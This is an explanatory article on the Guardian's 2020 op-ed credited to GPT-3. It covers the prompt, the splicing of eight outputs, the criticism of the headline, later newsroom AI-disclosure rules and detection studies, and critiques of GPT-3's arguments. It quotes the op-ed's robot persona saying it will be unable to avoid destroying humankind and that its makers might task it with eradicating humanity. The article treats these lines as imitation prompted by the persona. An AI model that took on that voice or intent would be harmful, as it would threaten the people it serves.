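# The Guardian's 2020 GPT-3 op-ed, "A robot wrote this entire article"

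## How the article was made

On 8 September 2020, the British newspaper the Guardian published "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?", an opinion piece credited to GPT-3. GPT-3 was a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore continue a text it is given. The American company OpenAI had opened it to a limited set of approved users that summer. GPT-3's assignment was to convince readers that they have nothing to fear from artificial intelligence (AI). In a note below the piece, the editors explained that they had assembled it from eight separate texts by GPT-3. Critics called the result misleading, and The Next Web (2020) objected on the day of publication that the Guardian had shown neither its edits nor the original texts in full.

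The op-ed's narrator is a robot that speaks as "I" and protests its good intentions. In the opening paragraphs, which Josh Bernoff reprinted on his blog in *Will GPT-3's AI make writers obsolete?*, the robot says it has "no desire to wipe out humans" and considers doing so "a rather useless endeavor". Later it offers itself as a servant that does only what people program it to do. Some of its reassurances are odd. It suggests that humans carry on "hating and fighting each other" while it sits in the background, and it suspects that its creators would give it the job of eradicating humanity if they could. It also wants rights for robots. The piece closes with a line from Gandhi about a few determined spirits changing the course of history, to which the robot adds "So can I", as Smith recounted in *California* magazine.

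### How GPT-3 continues a text

GPT-3 wrote text one word or piece of a word at a time. It split the text so far into these units and converted them into numbers. A network with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers set during training) then calculated how likely each item in its vocabulary was to come next. An explainer on the op-ed by RMIT, a university in Melbourne, gave the example that "time" is much more likely than "do" to follow "out of". The program picked one item, added it to the end of the text, and repeated the process, which takes more than 500 rounds for a 500-word op-ed.

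The user's only contribution to the wording is the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe how a model of this kind can carry out a task "simply by predicting what comes next". But when they gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news story to continue, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and produced replies to it. They got news articles reliably only after they put three earlier articles before the new headline, which made another article the likely continuation. Small changes in framing also affected quality. In *GPT-3* (2020), a July 2020 experiment with short stories, one user found that the opening "Here is an award winning short story" led to more polished prose with fewer spelling mistakes than an opening that named a fan-fiction website.

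The Guardian's prompt included a request that began "Please write a short op-ed". GPT-3 treated this as text to continue rather than an instruction to follow, because OpenAI had not yet trained it to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) points out that predicting the next piece of a web page is a different objective from following an instruction. Fortune (2022) gave the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, to which GPT-3 might well respond with more phrases of the same sort. Such requests often appear on the web in lists of similar ones. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, used the same example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

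Requests did often work, since an essay might plausibly follow a request for one, but they were unreliable. OpenAI's remedy, InstructGPT, came in January 2022, sixteen months after the op-ed. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the program's outputs, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on both. People comparing the full-size versions preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT more reliably followed explicit constraints, which would include a limit of 500 words.

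The Guardian had eight outputs, an output being one complete text that the model produces from a prompt. They differed from one another because GPT-3 did not always pick the likeliest next word. The setting that governs this is the temperature. Science Focus, a magazine of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, likens it to a "creativity index": the higher the setting, the more often a less likely word gets in. The network gives every candidate word a score, and the temperature T enters when the program turns scores into probabilities:

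probability of a word ∝ exp(score / T)

Suppose the program is choosing between only two words, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 their weights are e² (about 7.39) and e¹ (about 2.72), so the program picks the first word about 73% of the time. At T = 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4 and 2. The weights become about 54.6 and 7.39, and the program picks the first word about 88% of the time. As T approaches zero, it picks the first word practically every time, and repeated runs of the same prompt produce the same text.

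Two runs can diverge even when the less likely word has only modest odds. At T = 1, two runs facing this choice agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If they face ten such choices in a row, they agree on all ten less than 1% of the time. After the first disagreement, each run continues a different text, so one word near the top can lead an essay to a different argument.

Users set the temperature and could report it, as the short-story experiment *GPT-3* does. Neither the Guardian's note nor the later interviews in Press Gazette and *California* give the setting for the op-ed. It was presumably well above zero, since the editors described eight outputs with eight different arguments.

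### The idea and the prompt

Amana Fontanella-Khan, opinion editor of the Guardian's American edition, came up with the op-ed. An AI-written bedtime story gave her the idea, according to *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020), an interview for the trade publication Press Gazette. She worked on the op-ed with Liam Porr, a computer science undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley.

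Porr had already shown that GPT-3's writing could pass for a person's. That July he had started a blog under the pen name Adolos and filled it with self-help posts from the model. He was not an approved user, so he wrote a script and had a PhD student with access run it. For each post, Porr supplied a headline and an introduction, got several versions back, and published the best with very little editing. One post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached first place on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, with nearly 200 upvotes. The blog drew about 26,000 visits and 60 subscribers. *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3*, from the technology blog TechTalks, says it did so within one week, while MultiLingual's *The GPT-3 AI Language Model Might Be on Your Newsfeed* says within two. TechTalks doubted that the figures proved much, because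 most of the Hacker News comments were about readers' own struggles with productivity, a human had written the headline, and Porr had not disclosed his temperature setting, without which nobody could repeat the test.

Porr chose self-help because GPT-3, he wrote, was good at "beautiful language that touches emotion" and weak at "hard logic and rational thinking". An op-ed needs more logic than a self-help post, but the Guardian piece used almost the same method: people wrote the opening, the model generated several continuations, and people chose among them. The main difference was that Porr picked one version of each post, while the Guardian combined eight.

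The prompt for the op-ed had two parts. One was a request for "a short op-ed around 500 words" in simple, concise language, with a focus on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI". The other was an introduction of seven short sentences in the robot's voice. The editors quoted both parts in a note below the op-ed and presented them as what GPT-3 had received.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, a study of the op-ed's reasoning, Hinton and Wagemans print what they call the full prompt, which ends with two sentences missing from the editor's note. The first is a claim that AI will be good for humanity because it makes life "easier and safer". The second is an example, that self-driving cars will make the roads much safer because computers make far fewer mistakes than people. So the humans gave GPT-3 a topic, a conclusion and an argument for that conclusion, but readers of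 the editor's note could not have known about the argument. The note also puts the request first, whereas the full version begins with the robot's introduction and ends with the sentence about driving, immediately before GPT-3's own text.

Accounts differ slightly on who wrote the prompts. The editors said the Guardian wrote them and Porr fed them to GPT-3, while Hinton and Wagemans credit both the newspaper's staff and Porr. Both accounts credit humans, and much of what they wrote appears in the published op-ed. Here are the seven sentences of the introduction beside the op-ed's first two paragraphs.

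| Human-written introduction | Published opening |
|---|---|
| "I am not a human." | The same sentence, as the first line |
| "I am Artificial Intelligence." | "I am a robot. A thinking robot." |
| "Many people think I am a threat to humanity." | No direct match |
| Stephen Hawking's warning about "the end of the human race" | The same sentence |
| "I am here to convince you not to worry." | The same sentence |
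| "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans." | The same sentence, apart from one capital letter |
| "Believe me." | The same sentence |

Five of the seven sentences in the introduction reappear word for word. Four of them appear together in the op-ed's second paragraph and make up 31 of its 55 words. GPT-3 may have repeated the introduction when it began its essay, since a phrase that has just occurred is often likely to occur again, or the editors may have kept part of the prompt when they put the piece together. The published accounts do not establish which. Either way, the sentences came from the prompt, and Hinton and Wagemans list "text contributed by the task setters" among the things they found in the op-ed's paragraphs.

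### From eight outputs to one op-ed

Porr generated eight outputs because the quality of GPT-3's writing varied from one run to the next. Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that she was "totally blown away" when she first read them. She said the paper could have printed one output, which "would have been fine" but would have lost everything in the other seven, or all eight, which seemed too much. Instead, she combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. She also liked the range of tone and wanted readers to see both the "really cheeky" passages and the "really earnest" ones.

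In the editor's note, the editors similarly wrote that they had picked the best parts of each essay "to capture the different styles and registers of the AI", cut lines and paragraphs, and changed the order in some places. They added that they could have run one of the essays whole, and that editing the piece was no different from editing a human's op-ed and took less time than many. Porr later told Smith that all the content came from GPT-3's output, "but not verbatim". He may have meant only the cutting and splicing, or he may have meant that editors also reworded sentences, which the editors don't mention in the note.

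The published op-ed ran to 17 paragraphs and a little over 1,100 words, more than twice the length requested. It is harder to establish how much the editors cut. TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here's why* put the raw material at 4,000 words, which would mean that the editors kept a little over a quarter. But 4,000 is eight outputs multiplied by the 500 words requested for each, and the outputs did not keep to that limit. Because the editors combined passages from different outputs, the order of the paragraphs was at least partly their work and did not come from any single run of GPT-3.

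The news about the word limit came from the Guardian itself. Its American opinion editors published a follow-up article, "How to edit writing by a robot: A step-by-step guide", with a fuller account of the editing. Hinton and Wagemans write that it appeared the day after the op-ed, but their own reference list dates it to 11 September, three days after, and so does the article's web address. According to their summary, the editors now described problems that the note had left out: besides ignoring the requested length, GPT-3 had produced random lists of the kind found on the internet. The editors also reproduced one of the eight outputs in its entirety, so that readers could compare a piece of raw material with the finished op-ed. (A separate reply in the Guardian, by Albert Fox Cahn, carried the headline "A human wrote this article. You shouldn't be scared of GPT-3." It was an opinion piece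 about the op-ed and not part of the editors' account.)

The op-ed quickly drew more than 1,000 comments, many of them about the headline, and became one of the ten most-read articles on the Guardian's website. On 11 September, the date of the follow-up article, Tobitt reported more than 46,000 shares. TechTalks noted that the count on the Guardian's page had passed 58,000 by 14 September. Most of the sharing that week therefore took place before anyone could have read the fuller account of the editing.

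## The dispute over the headline, the editing and the disclosure

The Guardian's editors published the op-ed with a note below it describing their method. Critics doubted that the note could make up for a headline that credited a robot with the "entire article". They also doubted that the editing was as ordinary as the editors claimed.

### The Guardian's defence

Fontanella-Khan defended the piece to Tobitt three days after publication, first arguing that editors normally publish a writer's submission after "pulling the best, most interesting arguments". "It's what we do with human writers," she said. Newspaper custom supports this argument. A column carries its writer's name even when an editor has cut a third of it and moved the ending to the top, and few readers take a byline to mean that nobody else changed the text.

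She also had a reason for printing a composite of all eight outputs. GPT-3 sounded conspiratorial in some places, authoritative in others, and sometimes like "someone who's ranting in a Yelp review", because it had learned from all those kinds of writing on the web. A single essay would have hidden much of that range, so readers arguably learned more about the model from the composite. She called it "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be", but didn't claim that GPT-3 usually writes that well.

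Finally, in a note published with the op-ed, the editors gave the number of GPT-3 outputs, quoted most of the prompt, and admitted to cutting and reordering the text. The critics who attacked the piece that day took their facts from this note.

### The critics' case

Early critics objected to what the editors had left out, though they largely accepted that GPT-3 had produced the sentences. Martin Robbins, a science writer quoted in The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), compared the method to cutting lines out of a few dozen spam e-mails, pasting them together and "claiming the spammers composed Hamlet". An editor with enough text to choose from can make almost any source look good. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called the piece "an absolute joke" and said it would have been interesting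 to see the eight original essays. He said that splicing them only misinformed people who don't read the fine print.

Robert Dale, a specialist in language technology, made the same complaint at more length that December in *GPT-3: What's it good for?* Dale wrote that many of the impressive GPT-3 texts then in circulation were cherry-picked. People ran the same prompt several times and showed only the best result, which made the model look more capable or more reliable than it was. The Guardian's editors had called each of their eight outputs "unique" and "interesting" and said they could have run any one whole. Dale wrote that this sounded "more than just a little disingenuous" to anyone who had looked through a pile of rejected GPT-3 outputs. The Guardian had still not published the full set, so some of the eight may have been interesting because they read "like acid trip fiction". Dale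 acknowledged that the op-ed was a "playful experiment" and that nobody had asked readers to take its contents as true.

Jarno Duursma, a commentator on AI, was more concerned about the placement of the explanation. Duursma argued on Twitter the day after publication that many people read the headline and perhaps the article, but not the italics at the bottom, so they would believe that robots now write whole articles. Duursma based this on reactions on Twitter, not on a count of how many readers reached the note. But at least some people took the headline seriously. In a reply that the Guardian published that week, Albert Fox Cahn described the claim as "disconcerting for many", especially for people who write op-eds for a living.

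Charlie Beckett, a media professor at the London School of Economics who leads its project on AI in journalism, took neither side. Beckett told Tobitt that the op-ed was a "great example" of how text generation works best "when controlled and overseen by human journalists", and that it was a reasonable piece of journalism which had started an interesting debate. But Beckett concluded that there were "more human than robot errors". Beckett disliked the "tired cliché of 'scary robots'" in the headline, thought it odd that readers learned only at the end that humans had written the prompts and edited the result, and wanted to see the raw material.

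### What the headline claimed

"A robot wrote this entire article" can mean that GPT-3 produced the words, or that it decided what to include and in what order, as a writer does. A reader could also easily take it to mean that the piece shows what GPT-3 returns when someone asks for an op-ed.

The headline is nearly true as a statement about who wrote the words. Five sentences match the human-written introduction, and they total 36 words, about 3% of the op-ed. The editors may also have reworded some of the text, which would be consistent with Porr's "not verbatim".

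By the editors' own account, the headline is false about who selected and ordered the text. How much that matters depends on what a reader wants to learn from the op-ed. *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, by Hinton and Wagemans, treats it as GPT-3's work because each argument sits in its own paragraph and doesn't rely on the others. That is reasonable for judging the arguments one at a time. But because people joined the parts, the op-ed can't show whether GPT-3 could sustain one line of thought for 1,100 words.

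Without all eight outputs, nobody outside the project can check whether the op-ed shows what GPT-3 returns when asked. The composite was a fair sample if all eight were about as good as the published text, but not if two were good and six rambled. Even Fontanella-Khan's limited claim about GPT-3's "best outputs" has a problem, because the composite combines the best passages from eight outputs and GPT-3 never produced it as a single text.

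Other people with access to GPT-3 could rerun the prompt, and the research scientist Janelle Shane generated 12 essays that way the day after publication. Reruns are useful evidence about the model, but they can't recover what the Guardian discarded. Shane also presumably used the incomplete prompt in the editor's note.

### Was it like editing a human?

The editors also claimed in their note that editing GPT-3 was "no different to editing a human op-ed" and that they "could have just run one of the essays in its entirety". The follow-up article weakened both claims with its admissions about length and random lists and the one complete output it included. Hinton and Wagemans thought The Guardian clearly could not have presented that output as a "normal" opinion piece that an AI happened to have written, and they called the editors' original claims "somewhat exaggerated".

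The Guardian could have printed any of the eight essays as a curiosity, with the lists left in. If the claim meant only that, it was true but not very interesting. In *A Robot Didn't Write This Article*, the technologist Brent Bailey asked why, if every essay was good enough to publish, the paper hadn't run them as a series or given GPT-3 a weekly column. Fontanella-Khan worried that all eight would be too much, which explains why she didn't print the set but isn't evidence that each essay could have stood alone.

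Editors ordinarily cut lines and move paragraphs, but they don't ordinarily ask for eight versions and build one article from them. A TechTalks writer who had worked with many publications had never known one to do it: "They just reject it." The editors may well have saved time, as they said, but The Next Web pointed out that the detailed introduction could explain much of the saving.

The comparison has a deeper fault, which would remain even if the edits had been light. People read a human op-ed for its argument, so an editor can improve the prose without misleading them. But people read the GPT-3 op-ed largely to find out how well a machine could write, and every improvement by an editor made GPT-3 seem a better writer than it was.

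### Disclosure since 2020

The Guardian now has written rules on generative AI. Under Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026), last amended in March, readers are entitled to expect that the person named in a byline wrote the work. A senior editor must approve any significant use of generative AI, and the paper must clearly tell readers about it. The code covers outside contributors as well as staff.

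The 2020 op-ed would probably satisfy the section on AI, since few labels could be clearer than a headline announcing that a robot wrote the piece. It would have more trouble with the code's first clause, on accuracy, which tells journalists not to publish misleading information, "including headlines not supported by the text". A headline that claims an "entire article" for a robot, above a note about human cutting and splicing, comes close to that description. As for where a disclosure should go, the trade site Journalism.co.uk reported in *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools* that the paper would flag significant uses of AI in a footnote, which is where Duursma thought nobody would look. (The report itself ends with a line explaining that an AI assistant drafted it and a human edited it.)

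The rules mainly guard against failing to disclose that a machine did much of the writing. In 2020, the Guardian instead overstated the machine's share of an article.

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal ran an op-ed by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller that criticised the US Treasury secretary. When a reporter asked whether AI had helped draft it, Druckenmiller said "of course", according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). Nover (2026) reported in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the Journal had not told its readers and added no disclosure after Druckenmiller confirmed it. Paul Gigot, the Journal's editorial page editor, said that what mattered was whether a piece reflected "an author's original argument" and whether the author had the standing to make it.

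This argument has some merit. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) pointed out that junior staff and public relations firms have long ghostwritten op-eds for famous people, and that newspapers have seldom told readers. But in a column quoted by Talking Biz News, Gigot wrote that the Journal's own opinion writers may not let AI draft anything, because readers need to know that staff are not "subcontracting" their ideas or prose to a machine. It is hard to see why readers need that assurance about columnists but not about guests. The Guardian's op-ed would do badly on Gigot's test for guests because nobody held the opinions in it. Porr told Tobitt that GPT-3 had no opinion of its own.

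Other papers are stricter. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, contacted 24 American newspapers after the Druckenmiller affair, and none of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written op-ed. The New York Times had told its contributors in May 2026 not to use generative AI even to "clean up" or "rephrase" their writing. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated content on matters of public interest unless a named human editor has properly reviewed it, according to Media Helping Media, a journalism training site. The Guardian's editors reviewed GPT-3's text closely enough to rearrange it, so a piece made in the same way would probably need no label.

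Without a label, most readers would have to guess whether an AI wrote an article. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer tested this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (January 2025). They took 150 articles from American publications and had AI models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Four people who rarely or never used such models for writing judged a first batch of 60 articles. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly labeled about half of the human ones as AI. This is close to guessing, yet they were confident in their answers. Five people who often used the models for writing judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once.

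The panel achieved that impressive result as a group. The researchers had recruited four of its five members because their backgrounds resembled that of a top scorer in the first round. One member, judging alone, caught only 5 of 30 articles by the newest model in the test, and none when the researchers had told the model to sound more human. The articles were also short English nonfiction by models from 2024. So a newspaper could assemble a reliable panel of readers, but one reader's guess, even a confident one, is much weaker evidence than the panel's judgment.

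The only detection software to match the panel was a commercial program called Pangram. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues then ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online in the summer of 2025, and it flagged 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. They also ran it on 44,803 opinion pieces that three national papers had published since August 2022. The table gives the share that Pangram flagged.

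| Newspaper | Opinion pieces, 2022 | Opinion pieces, 2025 | Opinion pieces, summer 2025 | Other articles, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 0.2% | 4.3% | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| Wall Street Journal | 0.1% | 3.4% | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| New York Times | 0.0% | 2.6% | 2.94% | 1.80% |
| All three | 0.1% | 3.4% | 4.56% | 0.71% |

Two members of the audit team, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, had created Pangram, so checks on its accuracy matter. Hardly anyone used AI to write opinion pieces before December 2022, and Pangram flagged only 5 of the 5,029 published before then. If it wrongly flagged pieces at the same rate in summer 2025, about 2% of the opinion pieces it flagged that summer were false alarms. GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on 98% of a sample Pangram had labelled human, but on only 78% of a sample Pangram had labelled AI-generated. Errors of this size are much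 too small to explain the rise since 2022, though the exact percentages are less certain.

The flags are harder to interpret. Pangram found a mixture of human and AI text in nearly nine out of ten flagged opinion pieces from that summer, but it can't show whether the AI drafted the argument or polished a finished one. Most of the flagged authors were occasional guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists, while the flag rate among veteran columnists was under 0.5%. A year later, Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reported a similar check on a month of guest pieces at three leading papers. Pangram labelled 10 of the 310 pieces as AI and another 40 as partly AI-generated.

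Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI to write articles. Russell and colleagues took 200 articles flagged for AI use from their larger collection, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed it. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers.

An AI detector can raise a suspicion that neither side can settle. In November 2026 readers ran a New York Times opinion essay through Pangram, which estimated that over 70% of it was AI-generated. Harrison Dupré (2026) got the same result in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* The writer, a psychotherapist, denied using AI and asked whether writers must now document their work in case they have to defend it. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep notes or logs of any AI use, and that newspapers ask outside contributors to disclose theirs when they submit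 a piece. Leufer wanted a similar record in 2020. The Guardian had one in GPT-3's eight original essays, but did not publish all eight.

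## What the text showed about GPT-3's ability to argue

Most of the eight outputs are unpublished, so nobody outside the project can measure how much the editors' choices improved the op-ed, but simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could have been.

Suppose an essay has ten paragraphs, and GPT-3 has a 50% chance of writing a usable version of each, independently of the others. The chance that a single draft has ten usable paragraphs is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If an editor generates eight drafts, the chance that at least one is usable throughout is about 0.8%. If the editor instead combines the best version of each paragraph from the eight drafts, a paragraph is unusable only when all eight versions are, which happens once in 256 times, so the whole essay is usable about 96% of the time. Even if GPT-3 wrote a usable paragraph only 30% of the time, the composite would be usable throughout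 about 55% of the time, while a single draft almost never would be.

This calculation ignores the fact that good paragraphs tend to cluster, because a draft that starts well is more likely to continue well. In the extreme case, where half of all drafts are good throughout and the other half are bad throughout, splicing adds nothing, because the best of eight whole drafts is as good as any composite. The calculation also ignores whether the chosen paragraphs fit together, and ten good paragraphs from different drafts can repeat or contradict one another. So 96% isn't an estimate for the Guardian's op-ed, but it does show that a patient editor can assemble a clean page from a mediocre writer's drafts.

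Janelle Shane's 12 essays are the closest available match to the op-ed's raw material. Shane generated them at various temperatures and posted them on 9 September, remarking that GPT-3's task is "to be as formulaic as possible". She was amused at how many began by quoting Elon Musk and Bill Gates. This is probably because the Guardian's prompt includes Stephen Hawking's warning about AI, and people who quote Hawking on the subject often also quote Musk and Gates. The published op-ed doesn't open that way.

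Shane almost certainly used the shorter prompt from the editor's note, since the follow-up article is dated two days after her post. That prompt gave GPT-3 no ready-made argument to build on and ended with a different line. Her essays still show that separate runs can have much in common.

### Five arguments from the op-ed

In *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, Hinton and Wagemans assessed the op-ed using a procedure for evaluating human arguments. They rewrote passages in the form "conclusion because premise" and identified each argument's type. The type determines the argument's "lever", the usually unstated principle that links the premise to the conclusion. An argument from authority, for example, depends on the authority being worth listening to.

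The analyst then asks three groups of questions. The first group covers whether the argument bears on the topic and whether the conclusion adds anything to the premise. The second covers whether the premise is acceptable and the lever is solid, and the third covers whether the language is clear and consistent. One bad answer is enough to reject an argument, although the analyst can try rewording it first.

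Nine of the op-ed's 17 paragraphs contained a recognisable argument. The rest consisted of unsupported assertions, questions and text from the people who wrote the prompt. Hinton and Wagemans left out four of the nine arguments, two because they opposed the conclusion GPT-3 was supposed to defend and two because they repeated other arguments. They analysed the remaining five in full and accepted one.

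| Paragraph | Argument | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | People needn't worry about fighting the robot because they have nothing to fear | Criterion | Rejected as circular |
| 8 | The robot is a servant of humans because it does only what they program it to do | Definition | Accepted |
| 12 | AI needs attention because every other living thing does | Similarity | Rejected because the comparison fails |
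| 12 | Robots need rights because "we" have rights | Equality | Rejected as off topic and unclear |
| 14 | The op-ed contributes to the debate about AI because an American reader said so | Authority | Rejected because the reader is no authority |

In paragraph 7, GPT-3 argues that humans don't need to worry because they have nothing to fear. These are practically the same claim, so the premise gives no reason to believe the conclusion.

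The argument about attention has a false premise, since most organisms survive without anyone paying attention to them. Hinton and Wagemans charitably took "living thing" to mean a complex emotional being such as a person. They then rejected the comparison because they held that an AI cannot have emotions, a claim they didn't argue for. They also doubted that an AI's need for attention had much to do with whether people should fear it.

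The American reader has no name and may well not exist. Even if the reader is real, the quoted praise is only that the robot's writing is "certainly entertaining", which doesn't support the conclusion. GPT-3 may have been imitating a columnist who quotes fan mail rather than making an argument.

The argument for robot rights failed on relevance, since the assignment was to explain why people shouldn't fear AI. (The "clear directive" Hinton and Wagemans quote comes from the op-ed, not the prompt they print, but the prompt gave much the same instruction.) The argument also failed on language. The speaker is a robot, yet it says "Robots are just like us" and uses "we" for the humans who already have rights. Hinton and Wagemans thought this mistake was the clearest sign of a non-human author, because people usually know who they are when they argue. They would have accepted the argument as a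 respectable contribution to a different debate if the pronouns had been correct.

The servant argument passed because a program's actions ultimately come from its programming, and something that does only what it is told can fairly be called a servant. That assessment was generous. Hinton and Wagemans concede that programmers can't fully predict what an AI system will do and don't intend all of it, so the system isn't simply following orders.

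The conclusion is also not reassuring by itself because, as Hinton and Wagemans point out, a robot can serve some humans by harming others. The op-ed contains a version of the same objection. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2020), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, the robot predicts that it will be unable to avoid destroying humankind, because humans will program it to pursue "misguided human goals". Elsewhere, the op-ed presents the robot's obedience as a reason to trust it.

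One acceptable argument in five is a bad score, but the study is small. Hinton and Wagemans chose the passages and judged them with tools they had developed themselves. Even if the five arguments had been a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 70%. The Guardian's editors had already removed a good deal of irrelevant writing, so the raw outputs were presumably worse.

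More importantly, Hinton and Wagemans didn't compare the op-ed with human writing. Newspaper columnists also argue in circles and cite vague authorities, so nobody can say how far GPT-3 fell below them without putting human op-eds through the same procedure. Despite its title, the study also didn't measure whether the op-ed persuaded any readers.

Hinton and Wagemans's stronger finding is that GPT-3 was better at the form of an argument than at its substance. It produced five familiar types of argument, each recognisable enough to classify, but it was much less successful at making the premises support the conclusions. It also had trouble keeping to its side of the question. The two passages that they set aside as counterarguments may have been sound, but they opposed the position GPT-3 had been told to defend.

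Paragraph 12 also contains a factual mistake. GPT-3 wrote that "robots" means "slave" in Greek, but the word comes from Czech. Karel Čapek took it from *robota*, meaning serf labour, for his 1920 play *R.U.R.* (Pirodsky, 2020, *The Guardian's 'scary' new robot author didn't know the word 'robot' originates*). The op-ed's next sentence says that the word literally means "forced to work", which is much closer to the truth.

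The editors put "[sic]" after "Greek" but didn't explain whether they meant the factual error or the clumsy grammar. As Pirodsky noted, a link in the text, presumably added by the editors, led to an article with the correct origin. So somebody probably noticed the mistake and left it in. That is defensible if the purpose was to show readers how GPT-3 writes, but it seems inconsistent with a promise to pick the best parts.

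### Tests without an editor

OpenAI's researchers tested GPT-3's writing without letting anyone choose the best results, for the paper that introduced the model. They took 25 headlines and subheadings from the news site newser.com and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. GPT-3 produced five versions of each article, and a program kept the one closest in length to the human article, regardless of quality.

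About 80 Americans then took a quiz of 25 articles, roughly half by GPT-3. Leaving out the "don't know" answers, they identified the author correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another group, whose quiz used a deliberately bad model, scored 86%. The team repeated the test with 12 Reuters stories and GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, the length the Guardian had requested. Accuracy was again 52%, compared with 88% for the bad model.

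Accuracy varied a great deal between articles. Only 12% of judgements were correct for a GPT-3 story about a split in the United Methodist Church. Accuracy was just 61% even for the easiest one to spot, a story about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo in which the television host Megyn Kelly repeatedly tells him "You can change your mind".

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and the op-ed's poor arguments. The researchers showed 390 people short stories, news articles and recipes, some by people and some by GPT-3, and asked who had written them. Participants judged five texts each. They were right 49.9% of the time and guessed "human" about two thirds of the time.

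The researchers also analysed 150 of the explanations that people gave for their answers. They found that 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, while only 25% concerned what the text meant. Some readers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person. Training with worked examples raised overall accuracy only slightly, to 55%.

Checking spelling and tone won't reveal most of the op-ed's bad arguments. The circular sentence in paragraph 7, for example, is good English. A short news story can be convincing if it gives plausible details in a familiar order, and readers who can't look up the details won't know that the model invented them. (OpenAI told its participants not to look anything up.) But an argument needs a premise that supports its conclusion, and readers have to stop and think to check whether it does. Even readers who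 notice that it doesn't learn little about who wrote it, because people also make bad arguments.

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) paid workers to examine text closely using Scarecrow, a system that sorts problems into ten types, including self-contradiction, repetition and violations of common sense. Workers had to learn the system and score at least 90 out of 100 on a test before they could start. Ten workers read each paragraph without knowing its source, then marked and explained every problem they found. The study covered about 1,300 paragraphs by GPT-3, three smaller models and human journalists, each continuing the first sentence of a real news article. The workers made more than 41,000 marks.

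GPT-3's settings made a large difference. At higher temperatures it wandered from the subject more often, and at lower ones it repeated itself. The best combination was a temperature of zero with a "frequency penalty", which lowers a word's score each time it appears. With these settings, GPT-3's paragraphs had about as few marked errors as the journalists'. At the same temperature without the penalty, GPT-3 did worse than a version of its predecessor, GPT-2, that had less than a hundredth as many parameters.

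But GPT-3 made more real errors than the journalists, despite the apparent tie. One of the researchers checked 160 marks, half on GPT-3's best paragraphs and half on human ones. From the results, the team estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's paragraphs were justified, compared with 9% of those on the journalists'. Since both sets had similar numbers of marks, GPT-3 made roughly five times as many real errors. The exact ratio is uncertain because the estimate depends on one person's careful reading, but the gap is large.

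Dou and colleagues also found that GPT-3 tended to get stuck on a topic and keep rephrasing the same idea, which fits the repeated arguments in the op-ed. None of these tests used opinion pieces, though, and a single paragraph is too short to show whether a writer can build a case. The results also apply to GPT-3 as it was in 2020 and 2021, and later models argue far better.

### Who was speaking

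The op-ed's "I" is as unreliable as its "we". The people who wrote the prompt had invented the speaker, an AI with a mission to calm the public, and had given it the line that AI will not destroy humans. "I have no desire to wipe out humans" is the kind of thing this speaker would say next. Porr gave Press Gazette a similar example of the process, saying that a prompt about liberal politics would probably produce something about high taxes.

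Shane later showed how easily a prompt can change the persona GPT-3 writes in. In *Interview with a squirrel*, on her blog AI Weirdness, she introduced GPT-3 as an AI that was secretly a squirrel, wrote a reporter's questions, and published the answers unedited. GPT-3 wrote that being a squirrel was "very exciting" and involved plenty of food. As a tyrannosaurus, it denied wanting to eat its visitors and promised that it "would never hurt anyone". As the Chicago River, it said it enjoyed the green dye on St Patrick's Day.

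Shane acknowledged that these were leading questions, but argued that interviews with a supposedly conscious AI lead the model in the same way. GPT-3 had learned from many online examples how people expect such an AI to talk. Neither the tyrannosaurus's promise about visitors nor the robot's promise in the Guardian is evidence of GPT-3's intentions.

The same reasoning applies to the frightening line, "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind." People have written many stories and essays in which AI destroys humanity, so text in an AI's voice that raises the subject could easily continue in that direction. Anyone who dismisses the reassuring line as imitation has to dismiss this one too, rather than read it as a slip that reveals what the machine really wants.

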